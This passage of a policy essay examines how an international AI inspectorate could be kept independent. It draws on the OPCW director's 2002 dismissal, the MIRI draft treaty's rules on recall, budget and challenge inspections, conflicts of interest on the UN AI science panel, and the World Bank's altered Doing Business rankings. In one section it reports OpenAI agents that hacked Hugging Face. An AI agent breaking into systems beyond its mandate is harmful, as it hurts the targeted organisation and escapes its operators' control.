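He thought there was another motive. He had been trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent his inspectors there while the US government was arguing that Iraq had chemical weapons. If they had found none, the case for invading would have been weaker.

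John Bolton, the US under-secretary of state who ran the campaign, rejected this explanation and told the New York Times in 2013 that people who believed it wore tin foil on their ears (the Honolulu Star-Advertiser carried the article as *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*). His former deputy, Avis Bohlen, had told the Associated Press in 2005 that Bustani's Iraq initiative "made Bolton decide he had to go", according to the Sun Journal. Bohlen also thought that Bustani had overstepped, and another American official complained about his management, so Iraq and his conduct in office were probably both motives. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, tried to review the organization's management that May, but OPCW and State Department officials limited its access.

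The first attempt to remove Bustani failed. On 21 March 2002 the executive council voted on an American motion of no confidence. Seventeen members supported it, 5 opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion needed two thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes.

After losing in the council, the United States called a special session of all member states, where dismissal required only two thirds of those voting yes or no. On 22 April they dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. With 48 votes in favour, it would have taken 25 against to save him. Under the council's rule of two thirds of all members, dismissal would have needed 97 of the 145 member states, more than twice as many as voted for it.

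Financial pressure also helped remove Bustani. The United States paid 22% of the budget, and diplomats said it threatened to stop paying and warned that Japan and others might do the same. The United States and Japan together paid nearly half the budget. A delegate who thought Bustani was doing a good job could still have abstained to save the organization.

Bustani's own conduct under pressure was not entirely principled. Donald Mahley's *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties* (2002), read out at the special session, quotes a private document in which Bustani was prepared to give the post of deputy director to an American "freely chosen by the United States" if that could make the session unnecessary. On the same day, he had written to every member's foreign minister about the danger of letting large donors decide a director's future. The United States refused, but the offer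 suggests how much a director might concede, including in the wording of a report, if a government threatened him less publicly.

Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. Its *Judgment No. 2232* set aside his dismissal in July 2003. The OPCW had argued that the tribunal had no authority over a political decision. The judges disagreed, because ending an official's contract early is an administrative act even when the reasons are political. They found the stated reasons "extremely vague". They held that a fixed term protects the independence of an organization's head, and that it could not do so if members could end it whenever they liked. Removal might be justified for grave misconduct, but only after an independent and impartial body had heard the director's defence.

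The ruling came nearly fifteen months after Bustani's removal, too late to protect the office. Members had already chosen an Argentine diplomat, Rogelio Pfirter, to replace him in July 2002 (Gordon 2002, *New OPCW Head Appointed*), and Bustani did not ask for his job back. He received his lost salary and €50,000 in damages, which he said he would donate to an OPCW fund for poorer countries. The OPCW had to pay, so every member shared the cost, including those that had voted for him.

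More recent compensation has been smaller. In February 2026 the same tribunal awarded three months' salary to two deputy heads of the World Trade Organization who had lost their posts in 2021, according to Kanth (2026), in *Trade*. Neither sum would be large enough to deter a government that wants a director removed.

A fixed term makes a director independent only if the term is difficult to end early. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a four-year term, renewable once, but has no rule on removal. Member states removed Bustani with three years left in his term, though they had recently reappointed him unanimously.

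### What the MIRI draft's director could risk reporting

The director-general in the MIRI draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would also serve four years, renewable once. The draft does have a rule on removal, a single sentence that lets the executive council recall the director without listing grounds or requiring a hearing. The council decides by consensus, so both the United States and China would presumably have to agree to a recall. Renewal would need both of them too, so either could end the director's tenure after four years by not agreeing to a second term.

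If the director reports in the second year that a company has exceeded the limit on training runs, the danger to the director depends on where the company is based.

| Company's home | Could its government get the director recalled? | Could its government block a second term? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Only if China agrees | Yes |
| China | Only if the United States agrees | Yes |
| One company in each | Yes, because both would want it | Yes |
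| Brazil | No | No |

A director could report a violation in Texas and keep the job for another two years, because China would welcome the finding and refuse a recall. That is stronger protection than Bustani had, but it depends on the United States and China remaining rivals. If they were negotiating over tariffs or Taiwan, China might give up its support for the director in exchange for something it wanted more.

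In the fourth year, the same finding would end the director's chances of a second term. A director who hoped to stay might decide that the evidence needed another six months of checking. A second-term director could not be reappointed, so the most candid reports would probably come in that term, unless the director was already hoping for another post that needed American or Chinese support.

The most dangerous finding for a director to report would be that American and Chinese companies had each trained a banned model. Both governments might prefer silence, and together they could replace the director the same day. Yet this is the finding that every other country would most need to hear. A violation in Brazil would be safe to report at any time, so a director who wanted an easy career would have a reason to concentrate inspections there rather than in the United States and China.

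Besides recall, the council's members could apply pressure through the regular budget, which they would fund on a scale that the council sets. If they split it equally, each would pay half, more than twice the share that gave the United States so much influence over the OPCW.

A few changes would make the director much harder to intimidate. The director could serve a single seven-year term. Removal could require three judges from countries outside the council to find grave misconduct after a hearing. Two thirds of all members of the agreement would then have to vote for removal, so abstentions would in effect count against it. The director would stay on full pay until the judges ruled, but the judges could order a suspension if there was strong evidence of an offence such as selling secrets.

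The two frontier states might object to a director they could not dismiss, but they would still have a strong safeguard, because each could reject any candidate before the appointment. That power needs a limit, because a government that disliked the body's reports could wait for the director's term to end and then reject every successor. One possible limit is a deputy who takes over automatically when the post is empty, as happened at the OPCW for three months in 2002.

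## Choosing experts, conflicts of interest and funding

A director whom no government can dismiss may still publish slanted reports if the experts who write them or the donors who fund them have a stake in the result. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI faces both problems and already has safeguards in force. An inspectorate whose findings could lead to sanctions would face much more pressure than the panel, which only assesses research.

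### The rules of the UN panel

The UN General Assembly founded the panel and set its rules in a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity rather than as representatives of their countries. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep disclosing them.

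In June 2025, about five months into the talks, negotiators added the ban on UN employees and the limit per nationality to the draft resolution and made disclosure a requirement, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Each member has also promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

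The limits on nationality and affiliation restrain companies less than they seem to. With two seats each, 20 companies could fill the whole panel. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a June 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke counted four members whose main job is at a big American technology firm. The two members listed under the United States are both university professors, so all four company employees count towards other countries' limits. One of the four is Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian principal research scientist at Microsoft, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI*. Oweke's count leaves out Chinese firms, although Jian Wang, one of the two Chinese members, founded Alibaba's cloud business.

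### One vote on forty names

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. On 4 February 2026 Guterres recommended 40 of them. The General Assembly could accept or reject his list but had no other candidates to choose from. It accepted the list on 12 February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Ukraine and Tunisia abstaining.

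The US delegation called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate", a phrase that Newswav's *UN creates first global AI safety panel* used as a heading. The United States had let the founding resolution pass by consensus six months earlier. In February it objected to the UN's role in AI, in line with its wider opposition to global governance, so better rules on conflicts of interest would not have changed its vote.

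Ukraine supported the panel but was concerned about a potential conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts*. Because the General Assembly held a single vote on the whole list, Ukraine could not withhold support from one expert without withholding it from the other 39. Separate votes on each name would have solved this, but a hostile majority could then have rejected every American or every Chinese candidate. It would be safer to let governments send objections, before the list is final, to a small review committee that considers evidence about the candidate's interests and disregards nationality.

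The procedure gives the Secretary-General much influence. All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, so Guterres's successor could replace the entire panel at once. The two frontier states can veto candidates for that successor, which gives them indirect influence over the choice of experts. If a third of the seats came up for appointment each year, a compliant Secretary-General could do less damage before somebody noticed.

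### Who reads the disclosures

The resolution requires members to disclose their interests, but it doesn't specify who reads the disclosures, whether the public may see them or when a member must step aside. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The IPCC's member governments adopt its rules on conflicts of interest, whereas the AI panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the panel's rules and apply them to themselves and their colleagues.

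Governments left this gap partly because they disagreed about what the panel should be independent of. Developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everybody agreed that the panel needed protection from big technology companies.

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after only three months of work. A week later Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complained that it contained no declarations of individual members' interests. They were careful to add that this was "not evidence of capture". They compared three ways of handling declarations elsewhere:

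| Organization | What happens to experts' declarations |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone can search them in a public database |
| World Health Organization | It discloses members' interests before meetings and reports |
| IPCC | A standing committee reviews them in confidence |

Tucker and colleagues recommend that the AI panel publish members' disclosures in full, have a standing committee, and require members to step aside from work affected by a conflict of interest. Full publication might put off some good candidates, especially those who would have to reveal a spouse's employer or who live under governments that punish foreign connections. The panel could instead publish only members' jobs, shareholdings and research grants, and let a committee read the rest in private.

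The critics disclosed their own ties below the article. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network, whose fund is also a donor to the panel. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but readers can take them into account, which they can't do for the ties of the panel's 40 members.

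The preliminary report also presents a "broad consensus" and notes that no member is expected to endorse every point, but it doesn't show who disagreed about what. If the four company employees had all opposed a sentence about corporate liability and the other 36 had supported it, readers would want to know. Publishing dissents, even without names, would help outsiders detect conflicts that the disclosure forms missed.

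### The dispute of September 2026

The panel's first thematic brief, on the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, is dated 21 September 2026. Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The UN's standing position, in the FAQ, is that serving in a personal capacity and disclosing interests help keep members impartial, and that no UN official reviews or approves their findings.

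A conflict of interest gives someone a reason to be biased, whether or not they act on it. Ties to donors are particularly hard to interpret. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's co-chairs, is also co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that researches safer AI. Its first backers included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led a large investment round in Anthropic in 2021. An investor in Anthropic might gain from a brief that embarrassed OpenAI, its competitor, but might lose if the same brief led to stricter rules for every frontier company. Tallinn has also funded research on the dangers of AI for many years, and may care more about those dangers than about either company's profits. The tie is public, but readers can't tell from it which way a brief would be biased.

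Evidence of bias would have to come from the panel's work. One could check whether the panel had treated a similar incident at Anthropic more gently, or whether a member with a conflicting tie had removed a damaging sentence from a draft. The second check requires drafting records, which Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish. Until it does, neither the panel nor an accuser can prove much about whether the work was biased.

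Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the brief treats the incident mainly as a failure of the model, when OpenAI had built the system, chosen its goals and secured it badly. If they are right, the brief was convenient for OpenAI, since a scientific problem would cost it less than a lawsuit. But the brief also traces the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", and discusses civil liability and insurance. The slant they describe is therefore weak evidence that anybody's money influenced the brief.

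A simpler explanation is that some leading members have spent years studying how people could lose control of AI, and they wrote about what they know. Tucker and colleagues had already suggested in July that the preliminary report's emphasis on catastrophic risk mirrored the research agendas of the most prominent members, though they did not doubt those members' integrity. A disclosure form would not record a scientific conviction. The remedy for this slant is to have researchers with different views write each chapter together.

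Disclosure forms can also miss the combined effect of several roles that are each proper on their own. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines Bengio's work for the British government. He chaired a report that the government commissioned, joined the advisory board of a research programme and leads a project that the programme funds. In 2025 the government also announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the institute he founded. Kahl objects that although each arrangement may have followed the rules, nobody was shown to have checked them together. The UN panel needs someone to check its members' roles together, and that person could not reasonably be one of the co-chairs.

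### Disclosure, recusal or exclusion

Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid because few experts are independent of AI companies. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, published in Science in 2023, found that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Those who stay at universities often depend on companies for grants, computing power or access to models. Members of the UN panel are also unpaid, according to Citizen Portal, so they need income from elsewhere.

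Suppose an AI body asks ten experts to assess an accident at an AI company. Two work for the company's competitors and one for a firm that owns part of it. Three are professors whose laboratories receive money or computing power from AI companies. One runs a nonprofit that has a donor who invested in the company. The other three have no known ties. Seven have trained or tested frontier models: all three company employees, two of the professors, the head of the nonprofit and one of the three without known ties.

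| Rule | Experts who may write the report | Of whom have frontier experience |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone discloses and everyone takes part | 10 | 7 |
| Employees of competitors and investors step aside | 7 | 4 |
| Professors with company support also step aside | 4 | 2 |
| The body excludes anyone with any tie | 3 | 1 |

These numbers are invented, but every real body would face the same kind of trade-off. Disclosure keeps all the expertise but leaves readers to judge the ties, which few have time to do. It can also make matters worse if members feel that declaring an interest frees them to argue for it. Exclusion leaves the fewest conflicts of interest, but only one of the three remaining members could tell whether the company's explanation of the accident was plausible. The other two would have to trust that member or the company.

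Recusal of employees is the best of these options for most reports. In a report on an accident at OpenAI, recusal would have to cover employees of Microsoft, which owns a large stake in the company, and of Google, which competes with it. A rule that recused only OpenAI's own employees would let Microsoft's employees write about their company's investment and Google's employees write about a rival.

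Experts who step aside because of a conflict of interest can still be useful. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, invites such specialists to its assessments when it needs their knowledge. They may answer questions, but they do not write about or interpret the evidence on cancer, and they do not take part in the final judgement. An AI body could ask a Google engineer how companies normally isolate test environments and then have others decide whether OpenAI had been careless.

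The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a quota of no more than three experts tied to industry in each working group, with a separate advisory council for companies. A quota keeps some inside knowledge of the industry in each group and prevents industry from outnumbering everyone else. But in a group that tries to agree on every sentence, three people can hold out until the others give in, so a quota works best together with recusal.

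Putting companies on a separate council makes it clear whom they speak for. The UN and its telecommunications agency did something similar in July 2026 with the AI for Good Global Commission. According to Common Dreams, its co-chairs are Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, and Paul Kagame, Rwanda's president, and its members include the head of Amazon. People should be able to distinguish the commission from a panel of neutral scientists, provided the UN keeps the two bodies' work separate.

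Ties to governments need the same treatment as ties to companies. Many Chinese AI researchers work for state universities or laboratories, and an American professor may depend on grants from the US defence department. A rule that covered only company money would probably seem unfair to the United States, whose experts more often work in private firms, while one that covered only government money would seem unfair to China. In an inspectorate, the few people who write a finding about a named country or company should have no current financial tie to that company, its rivals, or the US or Chinese government. Everyone else could just disclose their ties.

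### Who pays the experts

The General Assembly told the UN to support the panel within existing resources and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. An AI company could therefore legally help fund the panel that assesses it. The donors named so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with money from the technology industry. The preliminary report does not give amounts or conditions, or distinguish money from in-kind support.

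The staff who raise this money work for the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which also coordinates the panel's secretariat. According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give that office the job and wanted to draw on expertise from across the UN. One useful protection is that the three people who help with editing and drafting take instructions on content only from the panel, although the United Nations University employs them.

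International bodies get most of their money from assessed and voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions are compulsory, and a formula sets each member's share. Voluntary contributions are gifts, which donors can earmark for a particular purpose. A government can withhold voluntary contributions without breaking a legal obligation. If it withholds assessed contributions, it does break one, and in many organizations it eventually loses its vote, as one member of the IAEA's board did in 2026.

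Earmarked funding can distort a body's work without changing any of its findings. Suppose an AI inspectorate can afford to visit 20 data centres a year, and the United States offers to pay for 20 more visits in Asia. Every report might be accurate, but the public record would make Asian companies look like the main source of violations because inspectors had looked there most often. China could likewise pay for extra visits in the United States, while a country such as Barbados couldn't afford to fund inspections anywhere.

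The World Health Organization, for example, came to depend heavily on donors. In 2022, its members' assessed contributions covered less than a fifth of its budget. Donors had earmarked most of the rest, so the staff had little money for health problems that no donor had chosen. That year, the members agreed to raise assessed contributions in stages to half of the core budget by about 2030.

Tucker and colleagues propose a common pool for the UN panel's voluntary money, so that nobody can link one government's gift to one report. The pool would be easy to set up, but donors could still stop giving. The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's future in its 2027–28 session. A panel that needs both new money and a renewed mandate has reasons to avoid offending governments just when it publishes its first comprehensive report.

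### A budget with two payers

Under the MIRI draft agreement, the United States and China would at first fund the regular budget. Poorer countries would not have to pay, and companies and foundations would be kept out of the funding. But either government could stop much of the work by withholding its money, without using its veto.

Suppose the inspectorate costs $200 million a year and the United States and China each pay half. If the US Congress delays its payment, the inspectorate has to dismiss inspectors or accept the missing $100 million from China. If it accepts, Americans would have good reason to distrust it, because all its money would come from China. The delay might be accidental, since Congress often passes budgets late.

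The UN limits any member's share of its regular budget to 22%, and an AI treaty could set a similar ceiling. All members would then have to contribute, though the poorest would pay very little. The draft's two-member council would also have to give up control of the budget, because other governments would be unlikely to pay for a body in which they had no vote. A reserve equal to one year's spending, or $200 million, would protect the inspectorate during a dispute. That is less than the chips in one data centre with 10,000 H100s would cost at the draft's estimate of about $500,000 for 16 chips.

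A charge on AI chips could also fund the inspectorate. If buyers paid 1% on a million chips a year at the same price, the charge would raise about $310 million. Customs offices or manufacturers would collect it automatically, so no parliament would have to approve a payment each year. UNMOVIC's income from Iraqi oil similarly protected it from donors. However, the charge would raise less if the treaty slowed chip sales, and a few companies would pay most of it. Those companies should have no say in how the inspectorate spends the money.

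### How pressure changed the Doing Business rankings

The World Bank secretariat's wish to please large member countries seems to have distorted the Bank's annual Doing Business report, which ranked some 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments advertised good rankings to investors and complained about bad ones.

In 2017 the Bank's leaders were negotiating a capital increase that needed China's support. A draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank later hired to investigate, concluded that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had pressed the staff to improve the result. Managers considered changing the method, for instance by counting only China's best-performing cities. The staff instead changed some of the data on starting a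 business, getting credit and paying taxes, which returned China to 78th.

Georgieva, who by then led the International Monetary Fund, rejected the conclusions about her. The Fund's board reviewed them in October 2021, decided that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role, and kept her in the post. Nobody has shown that China threatened to block the capital increase, although its officials had complained about the country's rank. The Bank's managers seem to have acted largely on their own initiative, because they knew what China wanted and how much they needed its support.

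The investigators also found that, for the 2020 edition, a senior official had told staff to change Saudi Arabia's data so that the country would replace Jordan as the most improved economy. They thought this was probably a reward for Saudi Arabia's importance to the Bank, partly as a buyer of its advice. Irregular changes also affected the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, which was ranked 34th when it should have been 28th. A country without powerful allies can therefore lose from such changes even if it has no part in the dispute.

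The staff who collected the data knew about the changes, but several told the investigators they feared retaliation. The problems reached the Bank's internal complaints system only in June 2020, almost three years after the edition that helped China. The Bank suspended the report that August and ended it in September 2021.

Its successor, Business Ready, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It gives separate scores for a country's regulations, its public services and how well both work in practice, but no overall ranking, so there is less to gain from altering one answer. The Bank also publishes the data and the scoring method so that outsiders can recalculate the results. It has written rules for how staff handle data.

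An AI inspectorate could adopt only some of this. It would have to publish a headline result, because a company either exceeded the limit on training or did not, and it could not publish its raw data, which would contain company secrets. But it could make later changes to a draft detectable. On the day a team finished its draft, it could send every member government a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the file. If the published finding differed, an independent commission could compare the two versions and demand a reason for every change.

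Managers could still put pressure on the team before it finished. At the World Bank, much of that pressure came in meetings and conversations with the staff who prepared the data. The inspectorate should therefore allow senior managers to discuss an open case with the inspectors only in writing, and give the commission copies of what the managers write. It should also refuse to sell advice to the governments and companies it inspects.

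## Rights to contest a finding and to start an inspection

Even honest inspectors make mistakes, and they may never visit the right data centre unless somebody asks them to. States without frontier AI therefore need, in particular, the power to contest a finding against them and the power to have a stronger state inspected. Few arms-control treaties have given small countries both powers in a form they could use.

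### What 128 agreements gave the inspected side

*Who Watches the Watchers?*, a project from June 2026, tried to measure how arms-control agreements divide these powers. One of its members, Meenakshi Neeharika Mangipudi, coded 128 agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre's database on three dimensions. Access is how far one side may monitor and inspect another, recourse is how well the inspected side can dispute the inspectors' conclusions, and burden is how much reporting and other work a treaty demands. Access and burden rose almost together, while recourse lagged behind both.

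The team also found that two-party treaties provided for more inspection and imposed heavier duties, while treaties with many members offered more consultation but weaker inspection. An AI body open to every country could therefore give most members a seat and a way to file complaints, while the few countries with the most AI chips kept the power to inspect.

The team did the project quickly, during the three-day Asia track of Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. Part of the result may also come from the categories themselves. An inspection clause gives one side access and the other a burden, so access and burden rise together almost by definition. Treaties without any oversight strengthen the pattern because they score zero on both. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from the same database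 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Other agreements provide only for consultation, which might count as some recourse but hardly any access or burden. If many do, recourse would correlate poorly with access and burden even if inspected states could defend themselves well.

Coding a treaty's clauses can show that a right exists, but not whether anyone has used it or which countries bear the duties. The team acknowledged the problem with duties, and its main example was the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which looks fairly mild if one only counts its clauses.

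### India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. All other members must accept inspections of their nuclear material. The five have voluntarily opened some civil sites of their choosing to inspection. They also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. All five are now strengthening their arsenals, according to a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

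India called the treaty discriminatory and refused to join. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and declared itself a nuclear power after further tests in 1998. The hackathon team argues that the refusal worked because India gained standing. India did eventually gain standing, but supplier countries restricted nuclear trade with it for about three decades before making an exception in 2008, and they might never have made one for a smaller country.

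Defenders of the treaty point out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 might have them by 1975. A country that gives up nuclear weapons also gains if its neighbours do the same. And since the five nuclear powers were unlikely to disarm in 1968, the alternative to an unequal treaty was probably no treaty. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built weapons outside it. But it can't deserve all the credit. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence, because it lacked effective verification and several countries with weapons programmes stayed out. Alliances and American pressure probably account for much of the restraint.

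The team thinks refusing an AI treaty would be less rewarding than refusing a nuclear one. A bomb can protect the country that owns it, but an AI system that escaped human control would endanger its builder too. This argument would persuade only governments that believe in the danger. A government that saw AI mainly as a source of wealth and military power would reason as India did.

Under the MIRI draft agreement, refusal can lead to attack. As a last resort, members may use cyberattacks or military force against a dangerous AI project in any country, including one that never joined. The executive council reviews each attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus. If the United States bombed a data centre, it could presumably block a finding that it had acted wrongly.

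### Why nobody has demanded a challenge inspection

*Containing chemical weapons* (The Japan Times, 2006) praised the Chemical Weapons Convention for giving all members the same duties, unlike the nuclear treaty. Any member may demand a challenge inspection of any other, and the convention's council can rarely gather enough votes to stop one. Inspectors have up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more.

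No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in almost thirty years. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba had accused the United States, but neither accuser had requested an inspection. Jonathan Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, gave several reasons. A request might expose an intelligence source, and the accused might demand an inspection in return. He also thought that inspectors would probably find a pattern of oddities rather than filled munitions. An accuser could lose a source and get an ambiguous report that the other side would present as proof of innocence.

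Syria's case suggests that the voting rule was not the only obstacle to inspections. In 2013 the OPCW's executive council told the secretariat to inspect any site that a member linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme, unless the director-general considered it unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The council could not stop such an inspection, but UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that no member used this right either. It suggests that governments feared the political risks of a formal investigation, and that a failed investigation could have damaged the procedure.

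The director-general instead agreed with the Syrian government on two special missions. These got inspectors into the country, but their terms depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, which left the missions open to accusations of bias.

Even a powerful state with a strong case may choose not to make a formal accusation. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain hinted that Russia had an undeclared chemical weapons programme but, according to UNIDIR, never formally raised this as non-compliance at the OPCW. A weaker state such as Kenya would have more to lose by accusing the United States, because it might need American aid or trade, and it has far less intelligence than Britain to support a claim.

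The right may still deter some violations, because a violator can't be certain that nobody will use it. The secretariat keeps preparing for a request, as the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) shows. But the deterrent is probably weaker than it was in 1997.

### Requests under the MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft agreement borrows the challenge inspection and makes it faster, but also easier to block.

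| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who may request an inspection | Any member | Any member |
| What the council must do | Nothing, unless three quarters of it wants to stop the inspection | Approve it by consensus |
| When the host must give access | Within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country | Within 24 hours of the council's decision |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 in any one country |
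| Time to answer a request for clarification | 10 days | 5 days |

The draft requires members to offer whistleblowers asylum or similar protection. If an engineer flew from Texas to Nairobi with evidence that an American company was secretly training a banned model, Kenya could therefore bring a good case without spy satellites. If Kenya asked the United States to explain, it should get an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days, but a site with 10,000 H100 chips could finish a banned run in about half that time.

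Kenya could also request an inspection immediately, but the draft sets no deadline for the council to decide. If the council agreed, officials from a member state could watch the site and search anyone leaving during the 24 hours before access. That might catch an employee leaving with a drive, but it would not stop the company from deleting its logs.

The limit of 20 inspections applies to the country being inspected, regardless of who requests them. China could therefore use up all 20 inspections of the United States by June, leaving none for Kenya to request. The limit is also the same for a country with hundreds of large data centres as for a country with two, where each centre could be inspected ten times. It would be fairer to scale the limit to the number of chips in a country and reserve a quarter of the inspections for requests from countries outside the council.

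The veto is the bigger problem. One remedy is to let an inspection go ahead without a vote if ten countries from at least three regions jointly requested it and the director-general found their evidence credible. Ten countries would also be harder to punish than one. The yearly limit would still guard against harassment.

### Letting unusual computing trigger an inspection

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a global network that collects power-grid data, chip-export records, patterns of cloud use and readings that operators volunteer. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, without anyone having to make an accusation. They argue that states do not make formal challenges when a great power backs the violator.

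They leave calibrating the triggers for later, and it would be difficult. Suppose that the network checks 1,000 data centres once a week and that four banned training runs take place each year. The figures below are invented, but any alarm would involve a similar trade-off.

| Setting | Chance of a false alarm per check | Share of banned runs caught | False alarms a year | Banned runs caught a year |
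|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1% | 95% | 520 | About 4 |
| Medium | 0.1% | 75% | 52 | 3 |
| Strict | 0.01% | 50% | About 5 | 2 |

The hypothetical inspectorate described earlier has 60 inspectors, enough for ten teams of six. If an inspection takes two weeks, they can do at most 260 a year, half of what the sensitive setting would require. The medium setting is manageable, but only about one alarm in 18 would be real. The false alarms might come from a popular new product or a heatwave that made the cooling work harder.

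Each false alarm would take up staff time and expose a company's secrets for nothing. The inspectorate could also run out of money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid. An AI inspectorate with a similar shortfall would have to ignore some alarms, and governments would suspect it of choosing which ones for political reasons.

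Before starting an inspection, the inspectorate could try simpler checks, first asking the operator for an explanation and then repeating part of the computation in a secure enclave. If these checks ruled out nine out of ten false alarms, the medium setting would lead to about eight inspections a year, three of them justified.

If the two frontier states had to agree on the threshold, either could insist on one that its own companies would rarely trigger. An independent technical committee could set a single threshold for all countries and test it on data from sites that inspectors had already checked. Publishing the threshold would let a company train just slowly enough to stay below it, but if the committee kept it secret, an accused country could not tell whether the inspectorate had applied it fairly.

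Adding some random inspections would reduce this problem, because a company below the threshold could still get a visit. It would also make an inspection less of an accusation, since the site might have been chosen at random. Missing data should also count as an alarm. Otherwise, the easiest way to avoid inspection would be to volunteer no readings, and the system would mostly flag the most open countries.

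The system could send each alarm to the host, the secretariat and an independent commission at the same time, because the director-general could quietly shelve an alarm that only the secretariat saw. If alarms were made public immediately, a company's shares might fall and a rival government might treat an alarm as proof. The commission could instead publish, every three months, how many alarms each country had caused and how many had led to inspections.

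### Giving every country the data

The test-ban treaty gives small states an unusually good way to check its secretariat's work. Its monitoring network has 337 facilities, which detect explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. Every member has a right to equal access to all the data, raw and processed. The data centre in Vienna lists and analyses events but leaves each government to judge whether one was a nuclear test. Barbados, for example, could therefore have its own expert check the raw data for anything the centre had left out.

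Sharing data also lets governments see when some of it is missing. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian radiation stations stopped transmitting. Other governments could see that the data had stopped, so a secretariat that wanted to protect Russia could not have hidden the gap.

AI data would be harder to share than seismic data. A seismometer in Kazakhstan records tremors from around the world and reveals very little about Kazakhstan's secrets, but a power meter at a data centre reveals how much computing a company has and when it is busy. An article in War on the Rocks argues more generally that verification can disclose more than the fact it is meant to establish.

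Some of the information could still go to everyone, including satellite images, national totals of imported chips and each country's count of declared sites. The power readings of individual sites could follow after a year, when they would be less useful to competitors. The readings would arrive too late to stop a banned training run, but members could use them to find out whether the secretariat had ignored an obvious one. Customer records and model weights should never be shared.

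Countries could have an equal right to run calculations on current data rather than to view it. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a data centre that several parties have verified and that can run computations without exposing the private data behind them. Kenya, for example, could send the centre a program that applies Kenya's own alarm rule and learn that the rule flagged seven sites when the secretariat had reported two. It could then demand an explanation without seeing any company's readings. The centre would have to limit such queries, because enough narrow ones could reveal a single site's readings.

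Small countries would also need people who can write these programs. The Caribbean states, for example, could share one office of analysts. The MIRI draft agreement offers small countries nothing comparable, since only the United States and China have a right to all of the technical body's information.

### An appeal, step by step

Suppose inspectors report that a university in Nairobi trained a medical model with 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations without the approval that the MIRI draft agreement requires above 10<sup>22</sup>. The university replies that a power cut destroyed a quarter of the work, so it had to repeat 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Without the repetition, the total would be 9 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which needs no approval.

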